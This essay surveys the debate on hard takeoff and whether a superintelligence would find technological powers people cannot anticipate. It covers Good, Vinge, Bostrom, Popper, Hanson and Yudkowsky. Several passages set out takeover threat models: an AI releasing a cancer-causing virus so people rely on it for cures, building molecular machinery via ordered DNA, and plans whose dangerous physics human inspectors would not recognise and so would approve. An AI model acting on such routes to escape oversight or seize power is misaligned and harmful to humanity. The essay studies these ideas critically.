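# Hard takeoff and new technological powers that cannot be anticipated

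## What a hard takeoff is, and what it means for a technology to be unforeseeable

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of machine intelligence from about the human level to far above it, so fast that people cannot respond while it is happening. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes enough years for governments, companies and other institutions to adapt along the way. Both end in superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in almost all intellectual work. The idea grew out of a discussion among mathematicians, science-fiction writers, philosophers and AI researchers that goes back to the 1950s. Part of that discussion is about whether a superintelligence would bring technological powers that nobody could have named in advance.

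Authors differ on how fast a "hard" takeoff is. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected a post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine appeared. In 1998 the philosopher Max More, who disputed this view, described it as a transition taking hours, days or at most a few weeks. Vinge replied that he did expect a very fast transition but hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be "ever so much safer". In those exchanges, a soft takeoff meant one lasting something like a century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries.

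A takeoff is hard if it is fast relative to the people who have to respond, so calendar figures are only a rough guide. Two years is a long time for a software company but a short time to negotiate a treaty. A fast takeoff can also be smooth. AISafety.info, an educational site, gives the example of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose "slow takeoff" is continuous throughout but still ends in explosive growth. A takeoff is a rise in intelligence, and it is unclear how quickly new technology would follow, since inventions also need experiments, factories and money.

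### Von Neumann, Good and the intelligence explosion

An early remark on the subject appears in an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and computer science. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technological progress so rapid that it seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam did not date the conversation or say what would cause the break, and he did not mention a superhuman mind. Vinge later observed that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress.

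The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, brought the idea of a superhuman mind into the discussion with his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
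3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can do the same in their turn, each from a higher starting point. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both stop quoting just before it.

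The argument's weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. The premises establish that the machine designs better than people do, but not that it can design something better than itself, or that each improvement will be as easy to find as the last. If the design problems get harder faster than the designers get smarter, the improvements taper off. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned this.

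Good's argument also doesn't specify how long an intelligence explosion would take. If each generation of machines took ten years to design the next, there would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but the takeoff would be soft. Christiano expects roughly this combination. According to AISafety.info, he thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. So recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design of AI and then uses the improvement to go further, does not by itself make a takeoff hard.

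A hard takeoff can also happen without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky, long the best-known advocate of the idea of explosive self-improvement, now thinks ordinary work by human engineers may produce leaps large enough to cause a hard takeoff before self-improvement does. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, listed recursive self-improvement as one of several causes of a rapid transition. Another was that engineers can edit and test an AI with the speed and precision of software, so they can try many more variants than human heredity offers.

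The simplest model in Sandberg's survey has no feedback. Human intelligence stays constant, and machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. If people perceive machine intelligence as an exponential function of Y, because they are poor at telling one low level of intelligence from another, then apparent machine intelligence grows as e^(a+bt). It looks flat for a long time and then rises rapidly through the narrow human range. If only the appearance follows this curve, better measurement would remove the surprise. Sandberg allows that a machine's ability to affect the world might follow it too, in which case the jump is real even without self-improvement.

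### Three claims in one word

Writers have long used "the singularity" for all of this at once. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), a collection of comments invited by the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom complained that the word stood for at least three distinct claims. Verticality is the claim that change will become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond ours will arrive, and in Vinge's version these minds drive the change. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is strong, because it means that people lack the knowledge and could not get it.

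Change could be fast even without superintelligence. If engineers could copy human minds into software, the supply of researchers could grow enormously even if no copy were cleverer than its original, and Sandberg finds that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once "mental capital" is copyable. Superintelligence could also arrive slowly. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) took seriously a scenario called Metaman, in which people and their machines gradually grow into one global organism, and he expected its takeoff to be "gentle". And a sudden superintelligence might still be predictable in some respects. Bostrom expected one to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whatever else it did.

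Arguments can still connect the three. Vinge considered speed a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He reasoned that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, people adapt much faster because they can try things out in their heads, and machines would run the same trials faster still. This is an analogy with animals and people, and More and Hanson both disputed the timing he drew from it. Vinge was less certain than his reputation suggests. In September 1998 he rated a "very hard takeoff" the most probable outcome. The second most probable, in his view, was that there would be no singularity at all because people would never learn to manage complex software.

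A year before the exchange, in a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) proposed using "singularity" only for the rapid change and calling the limit on prediction "the horizon". He argued that the limit depends on who is predicting and when. If "singularity" meant that limit, there would be no singularity for anyone who could make one meaningful forecast about what lay beyond it, even though the world would be changing just as fast.

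Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools. Accelerating Change holds that technology feeds on itself, so the past understates how fast the future will change. The Event Horizon school holds that smarter minds will make the future different in kind. The Intelligence Explosion school expects the feedback loop that I. J. Good described, in which smarter machines design still smarter ones. In Yudkowsky's view, the modest versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For instance, a forecast that extends a smooth curve of computer progress to 2099 contradicts both the Event Horizon claim that nothing past superintelligence is predictable and the Intelligence Explosion claim that progress will then run much faster than the curve.

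The word "singularity" has since become less popular. Sandberg counted nine meanings for it, and Bostrom opened his 2014 book by setting aside the "miscellaneous notions" people attach to it. "Hard takeoff" has a narrower meaning. It is a claim about speed, and someone can accept it while holding any view about how much of the aftermath is foreseeable.

### Grades of unforeseeability

"Unforeseeable" also needs defining, because a forecaster can be ignorant of a technology in several very different ways. It helps to rank them by how much the forecaster doesn't know.

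At grade one, only the date is unknown. In a February 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, the writer Arthur C. Clarke described a satellite that would circle the Earth once every 24 hours, stay above one spot and relay radio signals across nearly half the globe. He guessed that it was perhaps half a century away, but engineers put a communications satellite into such an orbit in 1964. Predictions can also be too early. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AI predictions includes Turing's from 1950, that by 2000 a machine would pass his test of holding a conversation like a person. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. That period has not ended, and Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, saw no reason to change the dates.

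At grade two, people can imagine the capability but do not know what kind of device would provide it. Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, some eighty years before the electronic computer, that machines might come to surpass their makers. A century later, Good could say more about the design, but he was still guessing. He thought the builders would need to understand the human brain or human thought better, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells work together as a start. Most of the progress since then has come from training large networks on data, with little help from any theory of the brain. Butler and Good could still think about how such machines would affect human life, because that question does not depend on how the machines are built.

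Grade three is a capability that nobody has imagined as a serious possibility. X-rays are a fair example. In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with electrical discharges in a glass tube when he noticed a glowing screen that no known ray from the tube should have reached. By Christmas he had photographed the bones in his wife's hand, and within months surgeons were using the method to find bullets and fractures. If the best physicists and doctors of 1890 had been asked to list the coming inventions in medicine, they would have had no reason to include X-ray imaging, and no way to tell from their list what was missing.

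At grade four, people would not recognise the capability even with the blueprint in front of them, because it depends on a fact about nature that they don't know. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set into it. An engineer of 1890 could have read the drawing but not said what the reactor was for. He would have had good grounds for predicting that it would do nothing, since radioactivity, the neutron and nuclear fission had not yet been discovered. Something similar happened with fission itself. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without knowing it and took the products for new heavy elements. Some of the best physicists continued to misread the process in their own experiments until chemists in Berlin identified one of the fragments as barium at the end of 1938.

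The difference between grades three and four matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a more capable mind by inspecting its plans. Inspection helps with a grade-three capability, because someone shown Röntgen's apparatus at work would have grasped the point in a minute. But an inspector who reads a plan that relies on a grade-four capability will approve it, because they see nothing in it that could work.

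A fifth case falls outside the scale because people already understand the technology itself but fail to foresee one of its effects. In the late 1920s the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, choosing them because they are neither flammable nor poisonous. Their makers knew the formula, the use and the date of sale. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine that destroys ozone. This consequence of a familiar product went unrecognized for more than four decades, and it involved neither a greater intelligence nor a new invention.

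Each grade describes a technology relative to what some group of people knows at some time, much as Bostrom said of the horizon, so a capability moves down the scale as knowledge grows. The large-scale release of nuclear energy was at grade four in 1890. By 1914 it was at grade two, because H. G. Wells could put atomic bombs in a novel but had no workable idea of how to make one. In the months after the discovery of fission, physicists could sketch a reactor, and the open questions were increasingly about engineering and dates. This progression took about half a century, and for the last few years of it at least some people knew roughly what was coming and could argue about what to do. A hard takeoff could move a technology down the scale faster than institutions can notice, and the knowledge gained along the way might exist only in the machines.

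## The view that a greater intelligence would find powers we cannot anticipate

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason why nobody can fully foresee inventions. He was arguing against historicism, his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history from laws or trends. McDonough (2021) sets out the argument in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the trends of his day and could not account for what people would later learn about growing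 food.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Popper found convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A doctor who predicted penicillin in full in 1920, including the mould it comes from and how to extract it, would have discovered it that year. Crooked Timber's *Futures Past* (2009) reproduces a passage in which the essayist Nassim Taleb makes the same point about the wheel. A Stone Age planner who could predict the wheel would already know what a wheel looks like.

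Taleb connects this to the law of iterated expectations in statistics, E₀[E₁(X)] = E₀(X), where E₀ is what a forecaster expects now and E₁ is what the same forecaster will expect later. If forecasters know that tomorrow they will think rain is likely, they should think it likely today. They can still expect surprises, because they can be sure they will change their minds about the rain without knowing in which direction. But the law applies only to an X that the forecaster can already name, and the Stone Age planner could not name the wheel.

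Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof, but said he had given one elsewhere. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, quotes his summary of the proof, which says that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This applies only to a predictor's own results. An outsider who is further ahead can predict someone else's discoveries, as a physicist today knows what the physicists of 1890 were about to find. A superintelligence might foresee our discoveries in the same way, while we could not foresee what it would discover. If Popper was right, it could not foresee its own discoveries either.

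Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's result follows from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. A professor can truthfully tell a class that they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is logically sound, but it matters little here because, as the article grants, the history of science is good evidence that more discoveries are coming.

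Another reply, which the same article mentions and sets aside, matters more for technology. Popper's argument rules out knowing how to make an invention before it is invented, but someone may still have a rough idea of what it will do. Early in the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. The argument therefore does not rule out forecasts at grade one (only the date is unknown) or grade two (the capability is known but the device is not). It leaves open how many future inventions will fall into grades three and four, which is a question of fact.

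Popper's argument also applies to every other invention, so it cannot explain what makes a hard takeoff special. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted long-range prophecies, such as the dates of eclipses, only for isolated, stationary and recurrent systems like the solar system, and human society is not one. Societies have managed without such prophecies partly because new knowledge usually arrives slowly and comes from people, whose work other people can follow. Within weeks of Röntgen's announcement, for example, other physicists were taking X-ray pictures. In a hard takeoff, many discoveries could arrive before anyone had absorbed the first. They would also come from a mind that people might be unable to follow, and most of the case for unforeseeable powers is about that mind.

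### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. A novelist can easily write that a character solved an impossible problem, but has to solve it to show how. Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and he wanted to write a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment. He once tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose entries on AI are largely Yudkowsky's work.

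In the 1993 essay, Vinge reported that other writers of hard science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years away, but their most diligent extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed to lie beyond this wall, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did. Vinge expected the next century to bring developments that people had thought might take "a million years", if they happened at all.

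Vinge also thought the new era would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals, and that such machines would no more be our tools than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The comparison makes it easy to believe that there are powers we cannot conceive of, since a chimpanzee that watches people build a dam cannot work out what the concrete is for. But Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for the period just after the event.

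Vinge then distinguished two ways a mind could exceed ours. Weak superhumanity is human-level thought at much higher speed. At a million times human speed, one of Vinge's own figures, a mind would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of thought, not just faster thought. A dog's mind sped up a million times would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but Vinge doubted that those years would add up to any human insight.

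A weakly superhuman mind would make discoveries that human researchers might have made in time. People would not anticipate these discoveries, but they could study them afterwards, much as a student learns in a few years what took physicists centuries. A strongly superhuman mind might find things that people could never understand, however long they studied. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

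The dog example does not show whether a better mind could understand things that a human mind never could. Dogs lack language, so each generation starts almost from scratch, while people write things down, build instruments and add to what others have found. If this ability is a threshold that humans have already crossed, a fast enough human mind might eventually understand anything a better one could, unless human thought has further limits of its own.

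The benefit of speed is also limited because a fast mind must still wait for experiments. At a million times human speed, an overnight chemical reaction would seem to last more than a thousand years. So weak superhumanity helps most in subjects where much can be achieved by thinking alone.

Vinge thought people could anticipate some features of strongly superhuman minds. He predicted that such minds would communicate at many different bandwidths, some far higher than speech, and that they might copy and merge pieces of themselves. Hanson and Bostrom later argued that people can predict a good deal more than he allowed.

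### Predicting the result without the moves

Arbital's article draws a narrower claim from Vinge's experience and calls it Vinge's principle. The principle is that people usually cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play those moves and do as well as it does. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict at least some of its moves.

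The principle allows a weaker player to predict many of a stronger player's moves. A club player can foresee Deep Blue's obvious recaptures, for example, and still lose because of the two or three moves they miss. The principle also applies only to predictions made with the predictor's own resources. Someone who runs a copy of Deep Blue will get every move right, but the copy is doing the predicting, and the person and the copy together play as well as Deep Blue.

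Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its exact moves because it played chess better than they did, but they still knew that it would play to win. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. As an agent gets smarter, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

Identical forecasts of two players' moves can go with different forecasts of who will win. Arbital shows this by inventing a second player, RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. This takes no skill, because if there are 20 legal moves and you give each one 5%, your probabilities will be right on average. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any given turn you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

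An example with invented numbers shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a move looks to you like a blunder, but you think there is a 5% chance that it is the best move on the board. Your opponent will win 95% of the time if it is the best move and 10% of the time if it is a blunder. To isolate the effect of this move, assume that an equally strong player takes over for your opponent afterwards in both games.

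- If RandomBlue plays the move, you have learned nothing about the position. The random draw happened to land there. Your opponent's chance of winning is 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 14%.
- If Deep Blue plays it, you have learned that its search rated the move above every alternative. Assuming that the search is reliable, the move is the strong one, and your opponent's chance of winning is 95%.

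You gave the move a 5% probability in both games, but it is very bad news when Deep Blue plays it and good news when RandomBlue does, because only Deep Blue's choice carries information about the position. That information is useful only because you could not work the position out yourself. A player with unlimited time and memory could follow every line to the end, and would know what the move was worth regardless of who made it.

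Go players saw something similar in March 2016, when the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it made a play that it estimated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

People can predict an outcome better than the means to it if they know that the agent is very capable and have some idea of what it is steering towards. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it in. Without a known goal, people can still guess at some intermediate steps. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could infer that its makers wanted to move electrical energy efficiently, whatever they wanted the energy for. Arbital presents all this as a rejection of the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours,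 so its position is more moderate than the idea of an opaque wall.

The chess example, though, does not by itself support the idea of unforeseen powers, which are options that people did not know existed. Kasparov did not know which move Deep Blue would choose, but he knew every move it could legally make.

### The air conditioner and the tenth century

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if we cannot anticipate all the strategies it might find. Greater intelligence is the usual reason, but a less capable system can also surprise us by searching options that people don't consider. In 2002 the researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits contained no working oscillator and instead acted as a radio receiver, picking up a signal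 from nearby computers. The algorithm was not intelligent, but it found a solution the researchers had not considered.

Strong uncontainability is a more demanding condition. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it has strategies that we would not expect to work even if someone showed them to us, because they depend on facts we don't know. Suppose you asked a clever person in the tenth century how people a thousand years later would cool their houses. They would understand the problem and could suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats up and releases that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands, cools and absorbs heat from the room. Even with the exact blueprint, the tenth-century person would have no reason to expect cold air from it, because they would not know how pressure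 relates to temperature or that electricity could drive a motor.

The air conditioner is therefore a grade-four capability for the tenth century, as the reactor is for the engineer of 1890. Someone from the tenth century could understand the blueprint after some lessons in physics, but no amount of teaching would help a chimpanzee understand it. Defenders of the view sometimes suggest that a superintelligence would also have powers that nobody could explain to us, even after we had seen them work. This further claim depends on strong superhumanity, whereas the air conditioner example requires only a gap in knowledge between people with the same kind of brain.

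Strong uncontainability also depends on the task. No intellect can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, because people already know how to play it perfectly. So defenders of the claim need to support it for each field where they make it, and they rely mainly on two arguments.

#### Rich domains

The first argument is that almost every real problem belongs to a rich domain, one with so many connections to the rest of the world that nobody can list all the options. Even a chess game is rich if it takes place in a room, because a player could try to win by distracting, bribing, or drugging the opponent, or by moving a piece while they are looking away. Similarly, Bird and Layzell's algorithm was working on a circuit board in a room full of radio waves.

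The chess tricks show that a list of options is never complete. But anyone can understand a bribe, so the tricks do not show that the missing options rest on unknown facts. Options of that kind exist only in a domain we do not fully understand. Defenders of the view give human psychology as an example, since it is complicated and people have often been surprised by what influences them. Chemistry differs in at least one respect. Chemists know its rules precisely and know why they hold, so we can be confident that no mind, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

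Advocates suggest that any superintelligence that can do more than report which theorems follow from standard set theory would have at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. The estimate is a judgement unsupported by data.

Complexity can also work against the smarter agent. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) discusses an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead, and that past some point extra computing power no longer helps. Weather forecasts deteriorate with range because forecasters have too few measurements. If a domain is rich because it is chaotic, a superintelligence may find it nearly as hard to exploit as we do.

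Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that humans are close to them. His evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The tournament measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, with random guessing at 0.5. At the end of the first year the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants. By the end of the second year they had reached 0.07. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead. They mostly lacked special expertise in the questions, yet they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. If ordinary variation among people makes that much difference, most people were missing a lot that could be predicted. But the questions covered months, so the result is weak evidence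 about forecasts over decades.

Sotala also cites a joint paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had disagreed about expert intuition. They concluded that people develop real skill where there are stable regularities and quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting have fairly stable regularities, while long-term political forecasting has almost none. This suggests that unforeseen powers are most likely in fields such as materials, drugs and software, where an investigator can repeat a test and learn from it. A better mind could far outperform us in those fields, but it would have less of an advantage in steering world politics over fifty years.

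#### Induction from past gaps

The other argument is that earlier generations have always turned out to be missing important facts. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they had the same brains as people in the twentieth. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to know the whole truth about nature. New understanding has also tended to bring power. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a recurring challenge in which a deeper understanding of the world leads to technologies with ever more power to improve and damage it.

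The induction from past surprises is a good reason to expect more of them but a poor guide to their size. Their size doesn't depend on elapsed time, since a Roman engineer would have understood a windmill from the year 1000 at a glance. The great change came later, when people began to learn systematically about things they couldn't see, such as electricity and microbes. Unlike people in the tenth century, we also have theories of ordinary matter that have passed very precise tests. This weakens the argument, because known physical law may close off some routes to new powers.

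It still leaves a great deal of room for powers we cannot anticipate, because an unfamiliar combination of known parts can be as hard to understand as an unknown law. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which living things mostly use 20 kinds. There are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of only 100 amino acids, and all of them obey known physics. Yet a biologist in 1990 who saw the sequence of an entirely new protein could seldom have said what shape it would fold into, let alone what it would do in a cell. The biologist would have had no more reason to expect it to work than the tenth-century observer had with the air conditioner, because the missing fact was the result of a very long calculation. I think this is the best version of the case for strong uncontainability, since it does not depend on modern physics being wrong.

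The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* takes the opposite view. It expects that a superintelligence asked how to make more paperclips would give familiar advice, such as buying good equipment and building near sources of energy and materials. The advice would be better than a management consultant's, but not "unrecognizable magic". That may well be right about factories as they are now. A tenth-century smith could have given similar advice about nails, and it would still be good advice. But cheap steel and powered machines later transformed nail-making, and the smith would not have suggested either.

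### Returns on unknown unknowns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) briefly considers how much a smarter agent would gain from possibilities we have not thought of. Yudkowsky notes that people in the twenty-first century can do things that would be magic to people in the eleventh, though a thousand years is not very long, and that humans are incomprehensible to chimpanzees, though their brain designs are not very different. The first comparison suggests what much more thinking time might bring, and the second what better mental algorithms might bring, so they correspond roughly to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. Yudkowsky concludes that we should give significant probability to almost any level of capability.

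He does not rule out powers that break the laws of physics as we understand them, since we may not know all the laws. But he adds that the possibility of an error somewhere in physics does not make any particular error likely. Newly discovered laws can also remove options, as when physicists learned after the nineteenth century that nothing can travel faster than light. The absence of visible alien activity is some evidence against powers that any advanced civilisation would use conspicuously.

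The section's most original argument is that ignorance should raise our estimate of what a smarter agent can do. Unknown options may be good or terrible. Yudkowsky's example of a terrible one is a financial contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. A rational agent benefits from this variety because it will ignore the terrible options and take the good ones.

This works even when the unknown options are bad on average. Suppose the best known option is worth 10, and an unknown option has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth −1,000, for an average of −890. An agent that can tell which it is will take the unknown option when it is worth 100 and otherwise keep the 10. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. In general, the expected value of the better of two options is never lower than the expected value of either one alone.

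The calculation assumes that the agent can tell good options from bad ones before committing to them. If it cannot, it should leave the unknown option alone and settle for 10, and the extra possibility is worth nothing. An agent with imperfect estimates will tend to choose options it has overrated. Midgley, for instance, searched for safe refrigerants but could not screen out damage to the ozone layer. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes. It would still have to run tests where thought alone was not enough, so Yudkowsky's argument supports a higher estimate of its powers but not an unlimited one.

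Yudkowsky was uneasy about the argument. It seems impossible to defeat, since anyone can answer a proposed limit on a superintelligence by saying that it might think of something we haven't. He worried that such an argument would sound equally convincing whether or not it was true. He wanted a procedure that would lead people to conclude there were no such gains if there were none, but admitted he did not have one. He also denied that unknown possibilities justify certainty that a mind slightly smarter than a human would take over the universe in five seconds. He placed the section last among his arguments for a hard takeoff because he meant the others to succeed without it.

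We can at least partly test this view in domains where AI systems already outperform people, by checking whether anyone anticipated the systems' best results and whether experts can understand them afterwards. Large unknown gains would seem less likely if superhuman systems kept producing refined versions of familiar solutions across many rich domains, and more likely if experts repeatedly dismissed results they later had to accept. Either finding would be weak evidence about a system far more capable than those tested.

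### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", is about a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter addresses the objection that Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining "impossible sci-fi technology" and that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. It also considers whether a decisive technological advantage would take a long time to develop.

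The book includes a story of how such a conflict might go. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes it, an AI releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one possible scenario because, as with Deep Blue, they are much more confident about who would win than about how.

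Defenders of this view have difficulty giving examples, because a power that an author can describe is no longer unforeseen. Readers who find the virus story far-fetched may reject the conclusion along with it, while an author who gives no example seems to be asking for faith. In the 2013 paper's story, an AI works out how to predict the structures of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the results to build molecular machinery. The first step no longer needs a superintelligence, since in 2020 the program AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them, and no takeoff followed.

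A conclusion can be likely even if every story offered for it is unlikely. If there were 100 independent routes to a decisive advantage, each with a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This calculation assumes the routes are independent. If every route required the AI to build something physical without people noticing, and that turned out to be impossible, all 100 would fail. So would any other route with the same requirement, including those nobody had thought of.

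## The view that much about such a future can still be foreseen

Even if we can't list all the ways a superintelligence might gain a new power, we may still know something that is true of all of them. Anything it invents will need energy to run, and won't send messages faster than light unless physicists are badly wrong. Critics of Vinge's "opaque wall" rely partly on constraints like these and partly on arguments about what minds want and what they can understand.

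Much of the case for this view goes back to 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on a mailing list. Vinge noticed that most people he had talked to before doubted that a machine could match a human mind at all, while the commentators mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Values and incentives

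Bostrom argued in his comment that if nobody could learn anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could tell which present actions would make it better, and there would be no reason to try to influence it. This does not prove that the future is predictable, because we might really have no such reason. But it is a problem for anyone who calls the aftermath unknowable and also urges people to be careful, because that advice assumes somebody can anticipate the effects of being careful.

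Bostrom then suggested predicting the future from values, since a superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world conform closely to whatever it valued. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and work out what each value would aim for. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because events, once on the track set by a value, would run to its end. If the value were pleasure, the track would end with matter arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. He admitted that people might be unable to work out what that arrangement would look like or imagine living in it. Like Deep Blue's programmers, who knew it would play to win, a forecaster could predict the purpose of the technology but not the technology itself.

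The prediction depends on how well the forecaster knows the machine's values. In 1998 Bostrom expected a superintelligence to share its makers' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. Engineers now train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing their goals by hand, and they have no reliable way to tell what goals a system has ended up with. Without that knowledge, a forecaster can use the track hypothesis to list possible outcomes but not to tell which one to expect.

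Bostrom also suggested that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if several independent agents competed. For example, agents that wasted resources would lose ground to those that did not, whatever machines they used. But he suspected there might be only one such agent. A hard takeoff makes that more likely, because the first system could be far ahead before a second existed, so economic reasoning is least useful in the fastest scenarios.

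### Hanson's fog

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and people don't have that handicap. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. In Hanson's view, human thought is general enough to grasp much about minds far more capable than ours. Understanding some of those minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

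Hanson also pointed out that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He cited the theory of quantum computers, which had advanced a long way after a few years of serious work, as an example of how quickly people learn about unfamiliar machines. He thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

This is a good argument that people could understand new powers after they appear, but a weaker argument that people could anticipate them. Röntgen's contemporaries grasped X-rays within weeks, but their capacity for abstract thought had not led them to expect them. Hanson's argument also depends on people having enough time to follow the reasoning. Nobody could retrace the centuries of thought that a very fast mind gets through in a day, so people would have to study summaries and trust whoever wrote them.

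Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, made the more modest argument that even insects successfully predict people in the few respects that their behaviour depends on. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often the right policy. People might likewise predict superhuman minds in some simple respects without understanding their thoughts. But a butterfly's model of the world does not include insecticide, so its predictions about people can be right for years and then fail when a new technology matters most.

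Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by processes below awareness. For the debate, he fell back on the milder claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

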